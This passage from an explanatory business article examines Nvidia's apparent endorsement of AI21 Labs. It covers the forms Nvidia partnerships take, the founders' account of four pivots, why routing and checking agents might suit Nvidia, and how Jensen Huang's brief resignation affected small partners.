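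The best reason to think that AI21 came up is Shahaf's account, in which Huang presents Israeli companies that Nvidia works with. AI21 could have been one of them, either mentioned by name or shown as a logo on a slide.

Nvidia's own lists are little help. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) lists eight model builders whose agents can run on the new system, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. AI21 is not among them, but it had stopped selling models by then, so it would fit better in a list of software companies. The day before the keynote, Meytal Vaizberg of Globes named three of the conference's exhibitors for Israeli readers: Decart, VAST Data and WEKA. These were examples, so AI21 may have had a stand too.

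On this evidence, Huang is more likely to have mentioned AI21 briefly among other Israeli companies than to have made a separate announcement about it. Nvidia's embrace of AI21 may also have had nothing to do with the keynote. Gilead doesn't mention Berlin or use the words "key partner" in the introduction to the November interview, and Nvidia could have shown its support in some other way, such as an agreement that Huang never discussed on stage.

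### What a partnership with Nvidia can mean

Nvidia uses the word "partner" for very different relationships. Some involve billions of dollars and others cost it almost nothing.

| Form of partnership | What happens | Example | AI21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Nvidia buys shares in the company | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, in the 2023 funding round |
| Purchase contract | The partner buys Nvidia's chips, or Nvidia buys the partner's product | Nebius's data centres in Israel | No contract reported |
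| Technical integration | Engineers make the two companies' products work together | Siemens, with Nvidia's agent tools | None reported for the new product |
| Joint selling | Both companies promote one product to customers | Anthropic, with the new safety system | None reported for the new product |
| Place on a list | Nvidia names the company among its supporters | More than 100 companies, with OpenShell | Possible in Berlin, but unconfirmed |

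Investment is the only one of the five forms with firm evidence for AI21. Nvidia took a stake in the company in 2023, as CTech reported at the time. That stake gives Nvidia a reason to speak well of AI21, which explains some friendly words from Huang even without a new agreement.

In purchase contracts, Nvidia is often the seller. On 30 November, it announced in *NVIDIA and Partners Power Israel's AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) that Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel in stages through 2030. AI21 is unlikely to become a customer on that scale, especially now that it no longer trains new models for sale. Nvidia could instead buy AI21's software for its own agents, which would be a much stronger recommendation than praise, but there is no report of such a deal.

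Technical integration takes work from both sides. In June NVIDIA (2026) announced that Siemens, Cadence, Dassault Systèmes and Synopsys were among the first companies to use NemoClaw, a set of designs for building agents, to automate parts of engineering. The agents run simulations and check designs, cutting weeks of work to hours. Siemens customers who want such an agent then have a reason to use Nvidia's tools, and Nvidia has a reason to keep those tools working well with Siemens' software.

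Nvidia has gone further with some AI developers. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* describes an alliance in which eight companies build open models together, sharing research, data and computing power. AI21 isn't a member, but the eight include Mistral, which AI21 once competed with, and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents and is closer to AI21's present business.

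Joint selling would probably help AI21 most. Nvidia already deals with many of the large companies that AI21 wants as customers, and AI21 has too few salespeople to approach them all itself. A place on a list is worth much less because it doesn't require Nvidia to do anything more, though AI21 can show it to a customer who is already interested.

In January, AI21 denied that it was discussing a sale to Nvidia and said it valued Nvidia as a partner and investor. Huang could therefore have used the word "partner" in Berlin in October even if nothing had changed between the two companies.

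### What the founders said in November

The interview with Shoham and Goshen appeared in Globes' weekend magazine on 5 November, two weeks after the keynote. The headline refers to their views on AI21's crisis and its new promise, and quotes one of them as saying that they went through the stages of grief in an hour. The joke suggests that the founders want people to think they got over the crisis quickly.

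Gilead gives the number of changes in AI21's business focus as four, without listing them in the introduction. The company's products suggest a likely list:

1. In 2021 it turned from Wordtune, its writing app for individuals, to selling businesses access to its models.
2. In 2024 it began publishing Jamba's weights, so that customers could run the models themselves.
3. In 2025 it launched Maestro and began selling a complete system.
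4. In 2026 it gave up standalone models and concentrated on making agents reliable and cheap to run.

By this count, AI21 changed direction about once every 17 months between Wordtune's launch in October 2020 and the release of its router in June 2026, though the founders may divide the history differently. That is a short time to build a product, find customers and learn what they need. A bank may take a year to test and approve new software, and by then AI21 could have been promoting something else.

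A more favourable view is that each change took AI21 further from businesses in which it had little chance. The last two also went in the same direction, from supplying a model to taking responsibility for the result. The products were related, so AI21 could use what it had learned from Jamba when it built Maestro.

The interview also covers the founders' mistakes. AI21 had already conceded the most expensive one in May, when it said that its models didn't bring in enough dependable revenue. CTech reported another problem in its account of the layoffs. Around the time AI21 wound down Wordtune, a growing number of senior researchers and executives began leaving for new start-ups. Whether or not Shoham and Goshen count this as their mistake, it must have hurt the company in the sale talks, because Nvidia was reportedly interested mainly in AI21's staff.

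The founders describe their separation from Shashua as healthy. Orbach and CTech both confirm that he left, but the claim that they parted on good terms comes from the people involved. Some circumstances support it. Shashua gave up his post as Mobileye's chief executive in the same month, so AI21 wasn't the only company he was stepping back from. According to CTech, he had also invested in AI21's 2023 round, and as long as he holds shares he gains nothing from a public quarrel.

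Others saw the departure as a defeat for him, and in July Vaizberg counted it among the setbacks that had weakened his standing with investors. Vaizberg's account and the founders' can both be right, because people can part on good terms after a business has gone badly. Shoham and Goshen also have a practical reason to play down any conflict, because the company has just lost most of its staff and a dispute between its founders could worry its remaining customers.

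Evidence from outside the company supports the main facts in Gilead's introduction. Orbach reports the same job cuts, and the product history is consistent with four changes of focus. The new product's merits are harder to confirm because no customer has published results from it, and "embrace" is too vague to show whether Nvidia tested it, agreed to sell it or simply welcomed it.

### Why Nvidia would support AI21

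Nvidia gains when companies run more AI agents, whoever makes the software. When Huang presented the new safety system, he said agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", which are all Nvidia products. Rubin runs the model, Vera runs the programs and tools around it, and BlueField monitors what the agent does.

Businesses will buy more of these chips only if they trust agents with real work. OpenShell helps by restricting what an agent may do, and AI21's work helps by checking whether the result is any good. If a bank uses an agent to answer questions about mortgages, software like OpenShell can stop it from accessing accounts it doesn't need or sending customer data outside the bank. But it won't stop the agent from quoting last year's interest rate, because that breaks no security rule. A checker that compares the answer with the bank's current documents could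 catch that mistake.

The two products would therefore go well together, although there is no published evidence that anyone has connected them.

Cost is the other possible reason for Nvidia's interest. Vaizberg said the two questions in the background of the keynote were the cost of AI and the security of agents. Nvidia's OpenShell addresses security, and AI21's router would help with cost by sending each task to the most cost-effective model.

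It may seem odd for a chipmaker to support a product that reduces the computing each task needs. Whether this harms Nvidia depends on how customers respond. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month at 10 cents each and spends $100,000. AI21's software then halves the cost to 5 cents:

1 million tasks × $0.05 = $50,000

3 million tasks × $0.05 = $150,000

If the company runs the same number of tasks, it spends half as much and needs fewer chips. If it runs three million tasks because each costs less, it spends 50% more than before. Nvidia gains whenever the number of tasks more than doubles. This is plausible while most businesses are still deciding whether agents are worth the money, but less so once they have automated everything they want to.

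Nvidia said in June that Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of its open models, was up to 30 per cent cheaper for complex agent tasks. A router that works with every developer's models could send more work to a model like this. Google runs many of its models on its own chips, so Nvidia would also benefit if the router moved customers from those models to open models running on Nvidia chips.

AI21's new mission of letting every company own its AI also suits Nvidia. Huang told the audience in Berlin that every company would become an AI company. A business that owns a model needs chips to run it, and usually buys them from Nvidia or rents Nvidia's chips from a company like Nebius.

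### How much the endorsement is worth

Nvidia supports so many companies that its approval does little to distinguish AI21. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) reports that Nvidia launched its agent safety platform with over 100 partners in late September, more than three weeks before the keynote. In Berlin, Huang told the audience that more than 100 companies had adopted OpenShell.

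Investment would be a better sign of confidence, because Nvidia would lose money if it were wrong. The research firm PitchBook puts Nvidia's investments in 2026 at $189 billion, as reported by Garfinkle (2026), in *Life after Jensen*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for $172 billion of this. The other $17 billion went into 27 deals, so the average is

$17 billion ÷ 27 = about $630 million per deal.

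That is nearly twice the $336 million that AI21 has raised from all its investors since 2017. Even if Nvidia had paid for all of the $300 million round that AI21 failed to complete, it would have been less than 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's investments for the year, so money was clearly not the obstacle. Nvidia had known AI21 as an investor since 2023 and had talked to it about a deal, but invested elsewhere. There is no report that it has bought more shares since the new product appeared.

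Some of the spending Nvidia has announced has not yet been paid out. Huang said in Berlin that the company had invested $10 billion in European start-ups and partners over the past year. Vaizberg described almost the same sum as investments and commitments, and a commitment may depend on conditions or take years to pay.

Even a weak endorsement can help a small company get meetings, but it takes many meetings to produce much revenue. If Nvidia introduced AI21 to 100 businesses, ten tried the product and three signed contracts at $500,000 a year each, AI21 would earn $1.5 million a year. That is about a tenth of the $14 million that 70 employees would cost at $200,000 each. To cover that cost, AI21 would need 28 such contracts, or more than 900 introductions. A joint sales programme might produce that many, but a sentence in a keynote won't.

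AI21 also has to worry about Nvidia becoming a competitor. Globes raised the same concern about Israel's cybersecurity companies. Nvidia wants to build security into the computing system, so customers may have less need to buy a separate product. The same could happen to agent optimisation. Nvidia already offers models, tools for building agents and software for controlling them. In early December, NVIDIA's *NVIDIA and US Technology Leaders Make Agents Faster and Safer* (2026) announced more products, which speed up the tools agents use and give companies more control over the agents. If routing and checking help to sell chips, Nvidia could include its own versions at no extra charge.

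Nvidia may still prefer to leave this work to partners. Checking an agent's answers means learning the rules of each bank or retailer, and the sums are tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. AI21 would be safest doing the parts that require close work with customers, though it has few people to do them.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned from Nvidia around 12 November, about a week after the interview appeared, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. The company reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

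While he was away, investors expected Nvidia to become more careful with its money. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle that start-ups should stop asking Nvidia for investment in the short term and try to buy chips instead, because prices might fall. Rolfes said Nvidia mattered more to private AI companies than any single investor, since it is also their main supplier and the company stock-market investors use to judge the whole industry. A change in its leadership could therefore affect start-ups it had never funded.

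AI21 had little to lose directly, because it had no announced investment waiting for approval and cheaper chips would have lowered the cost of running its customers' agents. The greater danger came through Nebius, its largest known customer. According to Garfinkle, companies that rent out AI chips were especially exposed because Huang had arranged and guaranteed many of their deals. Nvidia had said it would invest $2 billion in Nebius. If Nebius had run short of money, it could have cut a contract for AI21's software much more easily than its spending on data centres.

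Huang's return removed the immediate reason for these fears, and the Israeli data-centre plan that Nvidia announced a week later includes Nebius. But his position may not be completely settled. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported in December that US lawmakers intended to keep investigating.

The episode matters most to small partners whose standing depends on Huang's personal support. A new chief executive could forget a company that Huang had praised on stage, but would have to honour a signed contract. Technical integration would also be fairly durable, because customers would complain if it stopped working. Small partners are easy to drop because they matter little to Nvidia's results. The 27 smaller deals in PitchBook's figures together make up only 9 per cent of Nvidia's investments in 2026. Their small size also protects them somewhat, since dropping them would save little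 money.
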